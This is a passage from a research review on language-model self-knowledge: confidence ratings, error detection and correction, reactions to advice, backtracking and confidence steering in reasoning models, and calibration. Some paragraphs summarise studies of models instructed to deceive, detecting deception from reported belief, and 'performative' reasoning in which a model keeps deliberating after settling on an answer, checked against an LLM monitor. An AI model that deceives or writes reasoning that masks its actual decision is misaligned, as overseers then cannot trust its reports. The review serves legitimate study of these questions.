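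Because the user is fictitious, nothing depends on whether Gemma outputs "A" or "B". This limits what the choice can show, since it resembles a confidence rating with only two levels. If ratings reflect a general readiness to stand by an answer, they should also predict other behaviour, but the evidence that they do is poor. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), models often placed bets that were inconsistent with their reported confidence. When they could check their answers with a search tool, they sometimes failed to use it at low confidence and used it at high confidence. They also defended low-confidence answers and gave up high-confidence ones.

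A model's stated confidence can also diverge from its tendency to keep its answers during a conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as a user sent further messages, even when the user only asked it to answer again and its accuracy stayed flat. The model almost never corrected a wrong answer after such requests. Keeping an answer in a conversation differs from choosing to show it to someone, but a general readiness to stand by answers should affect both.

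Confidence ratings can also follow what a model takes to be true, even when it is prepared to argue otherwise. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely their answer was to be factually correct (reported belief) and, separately, how firmly they could defend it if challenged (commitment). When models were instructed to give false answers, reported belief fell more than commitment did. For Qwen3-32B on one set of scenarios, reported belief fell by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Low reported belief identified deceptive answers with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the researchers induced the deception, and up to 0.89 when models deceived without being asked to.

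Both measures are self-reports, and the instruction to give a false answer could easily explain why the model then rates that answer as unlikely to be correct. The result still shows that a model asked about correctness does not always report commitment. Correctness and commitment may be much harder to separate in ordinary question answering, where the model is not told to answer falsely.

The main alternative to commit-readiness is that the model estimates its own correctness poorly and uses that estimate for both the rating and the decision. The estimate might, for example, be higher when the topic is familiar. Such an estimate would predict abstention better than correctness, and the part of it unrelated to log-probabilities could also predict abstention better. Kumaran partly allows for this when he writes that a subjective estimate of correctness can count as confidence even if it tracks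 the truth badly. Changing the penalty for a wrong answer before asking for the rating could help distinguish the two explanations. A larger penalty should make a model less ready to commit without changing its estimate of whether the answer is right.

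## Detecting and correcting errors

A model can withhold an answer just by estimating that the answer is probably wrong, but to correct it, the model must also favour a different one. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues tested whether the signal at the post-answer position, which influences Gemma 3 27B's confidence ratings, also helps the model notice and fix its mistakes.

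### Answering, verifying and answering again

In the experiment, Gemma first answers a TriviaQA question without reasoning and rates its confidence with one of the ten phrases. In a new prompt, it receives the question, its answer and a line break, followed by an instruction to verify the answer by replying "Y" or "N". A third prompt repeats the question, the answer and this verdict, and instructs the model to give the answer it believes is correct.

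The researchers used greedy decoding throughout. With random sampling, a model might give a wrong answer by chance and the right one on the next draw, which would look like self-correction. Greedy decoding rules this out, so they argue that any improvement must come from an evaluation that changed the model's preferred answer.

Gemma's accuracy over 7,227 questions rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second, a net gain of about 270 right answers. Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 58.5% to 63.2%. But besides following a verdict, the second answers were usually discursive and often included reasoning, while the first were only a few tokens long. Reasoning can improve an answer even if the model has detected no error. To measure that effect, the researchers would have needed a condition in which Gemma answered at the same length without seeing its earlier answer or verdict.

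### Sensitivity and bias

When verifying its answers, Gemma replied "Y" to 98% of the right ones but also to 68% of the wrong ones. It could miss so many errors because it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, or because it can but rarely replies "N". Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each answer produces an internal impression of correctness, that these impressions follow one normal distribution for right answers and another of equal width for wrong ones, and that the model replies "Y" whenever the impression is above a cut-off.

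Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between them, and a negative value means a bias towards "Y". The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1:

d′ = z(share of right answers endorsed) − z(share of wrong answers endorsed)

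c = −½ × [z(share of right answers endorsed) + z(share of wrong answers endorsed)]

Since z(0.98) is 2.05 and z(0.68) is 0.47, d′ is about 1.59 and c about −1.26. The published values are 1.67 and −1.34, which correspond to endorsement rates of 98.5% and 69%.

A model with the same d′ and no bias would endorse 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so Gemma misses most of its errors because of bias. Some bias is sensible, since three-quarters of Gemma's answers are right. The criterion that would give the most correct verdicts is about −0.67, half as far from neutral as Gemma's actual criterion. At −0.67, Gemma would endorse 93% of its right answers and 44% of its wrong ones.

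The bias depends on the answer. The researchers had GPT-4o write three wrong answers to each of 1,929 questions, then asked Gemma to verify those answers and its own. The prompt called every answer, including Gemma's own, "the candidate's answer".

| Answer to verify | d′ | c | Wrong answers endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 1.78 | −1.14 | 59% |
| Plausible but wrong | 2.57 | −0.78 | 31% |
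| Related but clearly wrong | 3.07 | −0.33 | 11% |
| Unrelated | 5.08 | −0.14 | 2% |

Gemma has trouble catching its own errors partly because they are the wrong answers it treats as most plausible. The results for the other wrong answers are weaker evidence about self-evaluation. Gemma could answer most of these questions correctly, so it could have rejected a candidate's answer just because it differed from the one Gemma would have given.

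### Predicting which errors the model catches

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues argue that a first-order system cannot detect its own errors, because its confidence is always highest for the answer it chose. This claim is too strong for open questions, where a first-order system could label its answer wrong whenever the answer's probability is low. If Gemma did this, the log-probabilities of its answers should predict which ones it labels wrong.

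Among wrong answers, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted whether Gemma would endorse the error no better than chance (AUROC 0.48), while Gemma's confidence rating predicted it with an AUROC of 0.74. An appendix gives 0.53 and 0.70, which support the same conclusion. Across all answers, adding the rating to the log-probability raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.83.

The researchers say this rules out a first-order account, but it rules out only a simple one, because the average log-probability captures only part of the signal behind the answer. The rating and the verdict are also replies to nearly the same question. Log-probabilities were slightly better than ratings at predicting whether the answer was right (AUROC 0.76 versus 0.74). As in Kumaran's abstention experiments, ratings were better at predicting what the model did with an answer than whether the answer was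 true.

Linear probes at the post-answer position predicted the verdicts even better. At layer 30, they reached an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a combination of log-probability, rating and actual correctness. Among wrong answers, the probes reached 0.958 and the other measures 0.715. The researchers trained these probes to predict the verdict, which is wrong about most errors, and the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with correctness. The result therefore shows that the verdict is largely settled before Gemma is prompted for it. The researchers conclude that Gemma has more information about its own accuracy than its ratings express, but the result does not show that Gemma has a more accurate estimate.

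### Which errors the model can correct

Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. The third prompt included the verdict, so Gemma may have changed its answers partly to match the "N" in that prompt. Reversing the written verdict would have tested this.

When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right only about a third of the time, whether or not Gemma had rejected the original. Across the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, confidence ratings predicted these successes with an AUROC of 0.52, and the strength of the verdict did so with an AUROC of 0.53. Combining these with log-probability gave 0.475, no better than guessing. A probe at the post-answer position reached 0.614.

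This is better than chance, but the effect is small. A classifier that used only the words and lengths of the question and answer had an AUROC of 0.585 for predicting whether the second answer was right. The researchers don't say which questions that figure covers, so the two results may not be directly comparable.

The probe might just be detecting questions that Gemma sometimes gets right. To check, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and measured how often Gemma was right. Adding the post-answer signal to this measure still raised the AUROC for predicting second-attempt accuracy from 0.915 to 0.934. But both values are far above 0.614, so the check evidently covered a much easier set of cases, such as right answers that Gemma kept. It therefore provides little evidence about the 856 changed errors.

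Other tests gave higher numbers. When Gemma replaced GPT-4o's wrong answers, probes predicted success with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.64 to 0.71 for ratings and verdict strength combined. Success here mostly depends on whether Gemma already knew the answer. For Qwen's own errors on TriviaQA, the probe reached 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the other measures.

The researchers also tested Gemma on MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They analysed only the neutral cases, because Gemma rarely questioned its answers to the others. The probe predicted successful corrections with an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.51 for the other measures. But when trained on one task and tested on the other, it was close to chance (0.55 and 0.48). The verdict probe transferred better, at least from MNLI to TriviaQA, where it reached 0.93.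 If Gemma represents which errors it can fix, it does not seem to use the same signal for both tasks.

### Restoring and removing the signal

To find out whether the post-answer position influences the verdict, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues intervened on Gemma's activations for 1,000 questions. They hid the answer as in the rating experiments, which reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored one original activation at a time. Restoring the post-answer position at layer 30 brought d′ back to 0.89, a recovery of

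(0.89 − 0.09) ÷ (1.17 − 0.09) = 74%

Restoring the last answer token at layer 15 gave full recovery, as did restoring the last prompt token at layer 35. Restoring the token just after the line break, or one further along, had no effect at any layer, although probes could decode the verdict there.

Ablation gave a very different result. Replacing the post-answer activation with an average changed d′ by no more than 0.06 at any layer. Ablating the last answer token severely reduced d′ in earlier layers, to −0.21 at layer 22, but did no damage by layer 30, presumably because later positions had already received the relevant information. Ablating both positions did further damage at layers 25–29, most clearly at layer 27.

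| Ablated at layer 27 | d′ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 |
| Post-answer position | Within 0.07 of 1.20 |
| Last answer token | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.31 |

If the two effects added up, ablating both positions would leave d′ at about 0.76. The measured value is much lower, which suggests that each position can partly compensate for the loss of the other. The post-answer position is therefore sufficient to restore most of Gemma's error detection but not necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda described this pattern for components that can do the same job.

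The experiments don't establish what the two positions share. It could be an evaluation of the answer, or the answer itself, which later tokens then evaluate. Either would produce these patching and ablation results. Steering and swaps between questions helped distinguish these possibilities for confidence ratings, but the researchers used neither method on verdicts.

The ablation result also differs from the one for ratings. When Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues ablated the post-answer position alone in the same model, they partly disrupted its confidence ratings. A choice among ten phrases is easier to disturb than a yes-or-no verdict, but this probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because ablation in the yes-or-no task also changed the gap between the log-probabilities of "Y" and "N" by less than 1, compared with a gap of about 14 in intact runs. Whether the position is necessary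 seems to depend on both the task and the model, since ablating it in Magistral had no specific effect on ratings.

In Qwen, restoring the post-answer position recovered about 70% of the lost sensitivity, and the ablations followed the same pattern as in Gemma. But hiding the answer reduced Qwen's d′ only from 1.44 to 0.83. More than half of its apparent error detection therefore remained, probably because Qwen's chance of error could be predicted from the question alone. Gemma's near-zero d′ with the answer hidden doesn't rule out a similar contribution from the question, because Gemma's responses were then so biased towards "N" that they could differ little between right and wrong answers.

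### Changing an answer after advice

Verification gives the model no new information. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to outside advice, varying both the advice and whether the model could see its earlier answer. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*.

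In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, and the researchers recorded its calibrated log-probability confidence. A second prompt either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also described an adviser, another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser's answer agreed with Gemma's, disagreed with it or was blanked out. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy. They could also hide Gemma's first answer from it completely, which is impossible with people because they remember their choices.

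Gemma was much less likely to change its answer when that answer was visible. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice disagreed, those rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. With its answer visible and the advice blanked out, Gemma never changed its answer. Some changes with the answer hidden were random, because the researchers sampled at temperature 1. But random sampling cannot explain why showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21. The researchers call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar tendency in people.

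Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. If a model has confidence p in its answer and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

p(1 − a) ÷ [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

If p is 0.8 and a is 0.7, opposing advice should lower confidence to 0.63, and the model should keep its answer. When the answer was hidden, opposing advice shifted Gemma's confidence by an average of 2.58 times the ideal amount. In this example, a shift that large would lower confidence to 0.37, and the model would switch answers. Gemma weighted supporting advice almost correctly, with a ratio of 1.10.

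An ideal observer switches its answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the observer's confidence in that answer. Gemma was much more likely to change its answer in response to advice when it could not see that answer.

| Stated accuracy of opposing advice | Confidence below which an ideal observer switches | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
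| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

This benchmark assumes that the two models make errors independently, but according to the prompt, the adviser had been trained on the same dataset. If the models shared many errors, a disagreement would be stronger evidence for the more accurate model's answer than the formula implies, so some large shifts towards a very accurate adviser could be reasonable. Shared errors cannot justify following an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is no better than chance on these questions.

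Other models showed both biases to different degrees. The researchers could not measure confidence in o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, because its logits were unavailable.

| Model | Confidence gained from seeing own answer | Shift after opposing advice, relative to ideal | Changes after opposing advice, answer hidden | Changes after opposing advice, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
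| Gemma 3 12B | +0.21 | 2.58 | 85% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.20 | 3.40 | 74% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | +0.14 | 2.44 | 88% | 84% |
| o1-preview | Not measured | Not measured | 82% | 36% |

Showing GPT-4o its own first answer barely reduced the influence of opposing advice. When that answer was visible and the advice disagreed, GPT-4o ended up clearly underconfident in it. In Gemma 3 12B, the biases partly cancelled out, leaving the model slightly overconfident in its first answer under the same conditions.

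Further experiments narrowed down why a visible answer influences Gemma so strongly. In one, Gemma picked the even number from a pair, which it always did correctly, and the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its own, so it was not just copying the answer it saw. The visible answer's influence also persisted with invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt, so it does not depend on text in the prompt outweighing knowledge from training.

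The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size: Gemma changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. The researchers infer that Gemma favours answers because they are its own. The prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which could have reduced Gemma's trust in the answer. However, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a similar preference when they moved identical answers between the model's turn and the user's. This preference may contribute to Gemma 3 27B's leniency when it verifies answers that the prompt labels as its own. It endorsed 69% of its errors under that label and 59% when the prompt called them the candidate's, although the second figure comes from a smaller set of questions.

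Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues relate the choice-supportive bias to the second-order model, in which the judge treats the decision as evidence. Fleming and Daw consider this rational because the decision reflects information that the judge lacks. Gemma could benefit from its earlier answer in the same way only if answering again gave it partly new evidence. Kumaran and colleagues consider the confidence boost irrational because showing Gemma its answer adds nothing that it could not work out again from the question.

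Models can become more confident when they face opposition. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 three-round policy debates among ten models, which privately rated their chances of winning after each round. Their confidence tended to rise during the debates, even though only one side could win. These models were defending a position over several rounds and predicting victory, whereas Gemma was choosing between two factual answers after reading one piece of advice. Gemma gave disagreement too much weight, but models may not do the same in longer arguments where they keep reading their own case.

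## Confidence and backtracking in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning, called a trace, before they give a final answer. They often backtrack in the trace, meaning they check or revise what they have just written, typically after a word such as "Wait". In the previous section's experiments, researchers had to prompt a model to verify its answer. Reasoning models do this unprompted, so researchers can test whether an internal confidence signal influences whether a model keeps checking or stops.

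### Answer proposals

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, ran this test on Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and R1-Distill-Qwen, three open models with 32 billion parameters each. The first two learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning, and the third by imitating traces from the larger DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from three mathematics tests (AIME 2026, GSM8K and OMEGA-500) and two multiple-choice tests (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro).

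The researchers looked at what happens after an answer proposal, which is a sentence that reaches an answer and could plausibly be within a couple of sentences of the end of the model's reasoning. "Therefore, I think the answer is 107" is a proposal, but "Let me make sure 107 is correct" and "Maybe the answer is 107" are not. They used another language model to find the proposals, and it had an average precision of 0.89 against their labels.

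Traces contained an average of about eight answer proposals, but about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer. These single-answer traces averaged 4.7 to 8.6 proposals, depending on the model, so most of the checking did not change the answer. The reasoning before the first proposal may still have been necessary to reach an answer.

A backtracking word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" directly followed 52–62% of the proposals in the middle of a trace, but fewer than 2% of final proposals. Cheng and colleagues therefore used the probability of such a word to measure whether the model was about to continue.

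### Steering with a direction built from ratings

Each time the model proposed an answer, the researchers interrupted the trace and appended the start of a sentence in which the model rates its confidence in that answer from 0 to 9. The rating was the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. For example, probabilities of 0.2 for 7, 0.5 for 8 and 0.3 for 9 give a rating of 8.1.

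To compute the confidence direction, they then averaged the activations at the end of this rating prompt for 100 proposals rated above the median and subtracted the average for 100 rated below it. For comparison, they built a commitment direction by subtracting the average activations at mid-trace proposals from the average at final proposals.

They tested both directions on 500 proposals, half of them final. For backtracking, they steered at the last token of the proposal, with no rating prompt in the text. The table shows how much each measure changed between the strongest steering one way and the strongest steering the other way, using the best of five directions, one from each test.

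| Model | Backtracking probability, confidence direction | Backtracking probability, commitment direction | Rating (0–9), confidence direction | Rating (0–9), commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.74 | 0.81 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction changed backtracking about as much as the commitment direction did, even though the researchers built it from ratings at a different position. The commitment direction, however, barely changed the ratings.

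At full strength, the steering vector was as long as the average residual stream vector at that layer, whereas the vectors that shifted abstention in Gemma were at most 6–12% of that length. Cheng and colleagues report no control with a random vector of the same length. General disruption is still an unlikely explanation, because steering towards low confidence at Olmo's mid-trace proposals raised the backtracking probability by 0.30, while steering towards high confidence lowered it by 0.37.

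The transfer also depended on which test the ratings came from. In Olmo, the direction from AIME moved the backtracking probability by 0.59, while the one from GPQA Diamond moved it by only 0.24. Yet all five directions were closely aligned, with cosine similarities of at least 0.85.

Two controls address simpler explanations. The confidence direction might represent position, because highly rated proposals tend to come later in a trace. When the researchers matched the high and low groups for position, which removed 83% of the position difference, a direction built from the matched groups kept 89% of the original effect on backtracking. The ratings might also just reflect the probability of a backtracking word, but a direction built to separate high from low backtracking probability moved them by only 0.4 to 1.1 points.

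### Why the transfer might go one way

The one-way transfer fits the view that confidence is one of several influences on backtracking. If it is, changing confidence should change backtracking, but making the word "Wait" more or less likely need not change confidence.

To see what each direction might represent, the researchers used the logit lens, which passes a direction through the model's unembedding matrix to find the tokens it promotes most. Olmo's confidence direction promotes "flawless" and "perfected" at one end and "questionable" and "controversial" at the other. Olmo's commitment direction suppresses "However" and "But" and promotes the start of the marker that ends the reasoning. A direction that acts mainly on the choice of the next word would be unlikely to affect a rating, so the failed transfer may reflect this particular commitment direction more than commitment in general.

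The 9-point ceiling makes the confidence direction look weaker than it is, because most ratings started high and had little room to rise. Among proposals with low initial ratings, the confidence direction raised ratings far more than the commitment direction did.

### Confident sentences and longer interventions

A lower probability of "Wait" doesn't always mean the model stops reasoning. Cheng and colleagues took answers proposed mid-trace that were followed by a backtracking word. They steered only the last token of each proposal and checked whether the reasoning ended within 128 tokens. They compared steering with adding a sentence that states the answer confidently.

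| Model | Backtracking probability, steering | Backtracking probability, confident sentence | Traces ending soon, steering | Traces ending soon, confident sentence | Traces ending soon, neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | −48 | −3 | +11 | +16 | +6 |
| Qwen 3 | −70 | −14 | +16 | +27 | +18 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | −71 | −31 | +26 | +44 | +24 |

All figures are changes in percentage points. Steering suppressed backtracking words much more than the added sentence did, but it ended fewer traces. When the model didn't write "Wait", it usually continued in some other way. In two of the models, the neutral "So the answer is…" had more than half the effect of the added sentence, so much of that effect came simply from repeating the answer.

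Hedged sentences were less effective than steering at keeping the model reasoning after a final proposal. In Qwen 3, steering reduced the share of traces that ended soon afterward by 28 percentage points, compared with 16 for replacing the proposal with a hedged version and 5 for adding a hedged sentence. The researchers conclude that steering is the more reliable of the two methods. This is true for backtracking words and for prolonging the reasoning, but not for ending it.

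In a longer test, the researchers steered every token that the model wrote after a proposal. When they started from mid-trace proposals, steering towards high confidence shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average across the models and reduced the number of further proposals by 4.2. Steering towards low confidence added 2,511 tokens and 4.8 proposals. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most, partly because the researchers chose steering strengths that kept it stable. At a higher strength, Qwen's accuracy fell by 13.6 points and its responses became longer.

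Some of the checking lost when steering towards high confidence would have been useful. The researchers looked at wrong answers the model proposed to questions for which it had proposed the right answer elsewhere, in the same trace or another. Without steering, 16–17% of continuations reached the right answer. Steering towards high confidence cut this to 11% in Olmo, 14% in R1-Distill-Qwen and 15% in Qwen, while steering towards low confidence raised it to 18–19%. Backtracking corrects some wrong answers, but even with steering towards low confidence, it misses most of those the model could fix.

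### Steering from the start of the trace

Cheng and colleagues also steered towards high confidence from the first token, at a tenth of full strength, because in practice nobody knows in advance where the proposals will be. This shortened responses by 15% in Olmo, 8% in Qwen and 20% in R1-Distill-Qwen.

Olmo's accuracy on AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. The test has only 30 problems, each attempted four times, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −13.3 to +2.5 points. Olmo's average loss across all five tests was smaller, 2.3 points, but the interval for that loss excludes zero. The researchers suggest that steering makes the model overconfident at early steps, where backtracking matters most.

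Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering cut Olmo's average accuracy loss to 0.7 points, but also halved the reduction in length. The delay didn't help R1-Distill-Qwen on AIME, where accuracy fell from 63.3% to 60.8% with immediate steering and to 58.3% with delayed steering, though differences this small could be due to chance.

### Confidence and commitment without steering

Steering shows that the confidence direction can control backtracking, but not that it normally does. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and looked for evidence in unsteered traces by measuring how far the activations at each proposal lay along the direction. The rank correlation between this measure and whether the proposal was final was 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for the ratings themselves.

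In R1-Distill-Qwen, the confidence measure had zero correlation with whether a proposal would be the last, even though steering along the confidence direction changed backtracking more in this model than in the other two. The measure did correlate with the probability of a backtracking word (−0.46), so it carried some information about the next token. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may strengthen the link between confidence and commitment, but this is only a hypothesis because they compared one distilled model with two others.

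Models also sometimes stop reasoning without being confident. Some traces end with a remark that the model has spent a long time on the problem and will go with its current answer. The researchers infer that high confidence may be sufficient but not necessary for a model to commit to an answer.

Kumaran proposed that ratings reflect readiness to stand by an answer. A direction built from ratings affects commitment, which is consistent with this proposal. But within a trace, the correlation between ratings and commitment was only 0.22 (the highest possible value was 0.57), and it was 0.13 in traces with wrong final answers. However, ending a trace is a different choice from showing an answer to a user.

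### Probes for answers and their correctness

A model might keep checking because it is unsure, or because it has learned to write that way. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained probes to predict the model's final answer from the pooled activations of all the tokens so far. They compared the probes with a monitor, another language model that read the same part of the trace and reported which answer, if any, the reasoning model had settled on.

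On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the probes could often predict the final answer near the start of the trace, long before the monitor could. On GPQA Diamond, whose questions are much harder, the probes and the monitor improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond, but the contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS (0.435 and 0.227). Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model keeps deliberating in writing after it has internally settled on an answer. However, a probe can also succeed early if the model only leans towards an answer that later checking seldom changes, which is likely on easy questions.

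In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% of the steps in the rest. This roughly twofold difference supports a link with uncertainty, but it falls well short of the abstract's claim that such events occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief. Question difficulty could also explain both the lower confidence and the extra backtracking.

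Reconsiderations did not consistently follow large shifts in the probe's prediction. In DeepSeek-R1, they were twice as common in the ten steps after such a shift on MMLU, but not on GPQA Diamond. In GPT-OSS, they tended to come before the shifts. Cheng and colleagues' steering adds evidence that these correlations could not provide, because it changed an internal signal at a chosen proposal and backtracking changed with it.

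Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct. In an 8-billion-parameter distilled model, the AUROC was 0.84 on MATH but 0.67 on logic puzzles, and probes transferred poorly from maths to logic. On MATH, stopping once the probe put an answer's chance of being correct at 85% or more saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of answers saved a similar share of tokens but was about five points less accurate.

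Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes whether its answers are correct but fails to use that information efficiently. The saving shows that the model checks more than it needs to. But the probe learned from labelled answers, and the model might use the same information with a stricter threshold for stopping. Nobody has tested whether this correctness signal lies along Cheng and colleagues' confidence direction.

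### Decisions made before the reasoning

Some decisions are predictable before a model starts reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave two reasoning models the option to call a software tool. Linear probes predicted whether the models would call it, with an AUROC above 0.9, before they wrote any reasoning. At the strongest setting, steering along a tool-call direction reversed 11–79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and whether it pushed toward or away from a tool call. Steering with vectors from an unrelated task reversed none. The steered reasoning was often longer and argued for the new decision. In one case, a model that had correctly said it could not play a song set the volume to 100 when steered.

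The evidence for answers comes mainly from models not trained as reasoning models. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) predicted the yes-or-no answers of five instruction-tuned models before the models reasoned, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. On logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88. Steering along the directions used for these predictions often reversed the answers, but rarely did so in the one reasoning model they tested. Early commitment may therefore explain some of the repeated proposals on easy questions, but it is a less likely explanation when the model has to work out the answer.

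### Whether reasoning improves stated confidence

If checking an answer gives a model new evidence about it, the model's confidence ratings should improve as it reasons. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. This evidence is slightly weaker than it appears, because the published scores for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical on every dataset, which is probably a copying error.

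On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was hardly more accurate than its counterpart, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the counterpart. To find out why, Yoon and colleagues edited its reasoning traces and asked it again for an answer and a confidence rating.

| Removed from the trace | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Explicit reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
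| Hedging phrases such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| The whole trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning traces hurt calibration the most, while removing the model's explicit discussion of its confidence had little effect. Without the alternatives and backtracking, the traces contained only material that supports the final answer, so the model's overconfidence after reading them is unsurprising. Forcing the model to continue after it had finished did not reliably improve calibration further.

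Calibration depends on training as well as the length of the trace. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked models to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years, then compared that chance with official life tables. Five reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six chat models, although all were prompted to reason step by step and the two groups guessed about equally well.

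The benefit is less consistent for obscure facts. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, found that training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning traces cut its ECE on AIME problems from 0.752 to 0.240, mostly because its accuracy rose from 10% to 66%. On SimpleQA, where accuracy stayed below 8%, ECE rose from 0.623 to 0.702. After training, the model declined only 76 questions across two factual tests, down from 2,492, even though it had not become much more knowledgeable.

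More reasoning can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examines questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. ECE on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude between the lowest and highest levels. Because every answer was wrong, ECE equals average confidence here, so both models became more confident in their wrong answers. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that larger reasoning budgets also worsened calibration when models judged how confident experts were in claims about climate and health. Searching for evidence helped far more than extra reasoning. Reasoning can bring out alternatives the model already knows, but it can't supply missing facts.

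*CALIBER* (2026) treats a model's confidence rating before reasoning as an estimate of whether it can solve the question, and its rating afterwards as an estimate of whether a particular answer is right. A model could therefore reasonably give a low rating first and a high one later.

*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) argues that a model has no useful hidden confidence signal to report before it reasons. On 270 questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's confidence ratings had an AUROC of 0.56 without reasoning, 0.80 with up to 500 reasoning tokens and as much as 0.88 with more. On factual questions, the ratings improved even though accuracy did not. A second model that read only the reasoning trace could recover similar confidence values, which suggests that the rating may just summarise the alternatives in the text.

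A model can fail to report information that a probe can read, so poor ratings don't show that a signal is absent. On the factual questions alone, the AUROC without reasoning was already 0.66. The second model's success shows that the trace contains enough information to predict the rating, but the first model may not have computed its rating from the text. Cheng and colleagues found a confidence direction in the same model, and in Magistral, confidence became easier to read from the activations as the reasoning progressed. Both findings are compatible with a weaker version of Podolak and Verma's view, in which the model builds up an internal confidence signal from the alternatives it has written down.

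## What behaviour alone can show about self-knowledge

Probing and steering require access to a model's activations, which most commercial developers do not give to outsiders. Behavioural tests need only the model's outputs and sometimes its token probabilities, so they work on almost any model. Researchers using these tests have reached opposite conclusions about whether models know which questions they can answer.

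### Two games without confidence ratings

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) argues that a model's descriptions of itself are poor evidence because its training text contains so many people describing their own minds. Animals cannot give such descriptions, so researchers often let them skip trials and check whether they skip the ones they would have got wrong. Ackerman adapted this method into two games for language models.

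In the Delegate Game, a model answers each question itself or passes it to a teammate, aiming to maximise the team's correct answers. The prompt begins with a constructed record of 50 earlier questions, which shows how often the teammate was right. The game's questions came from GPQA and SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Ackerman had already tested each model on these questions without a teammate. A model that can judge its own chances should delegate the questions it got wrong in this baseline test more often than those it got right.

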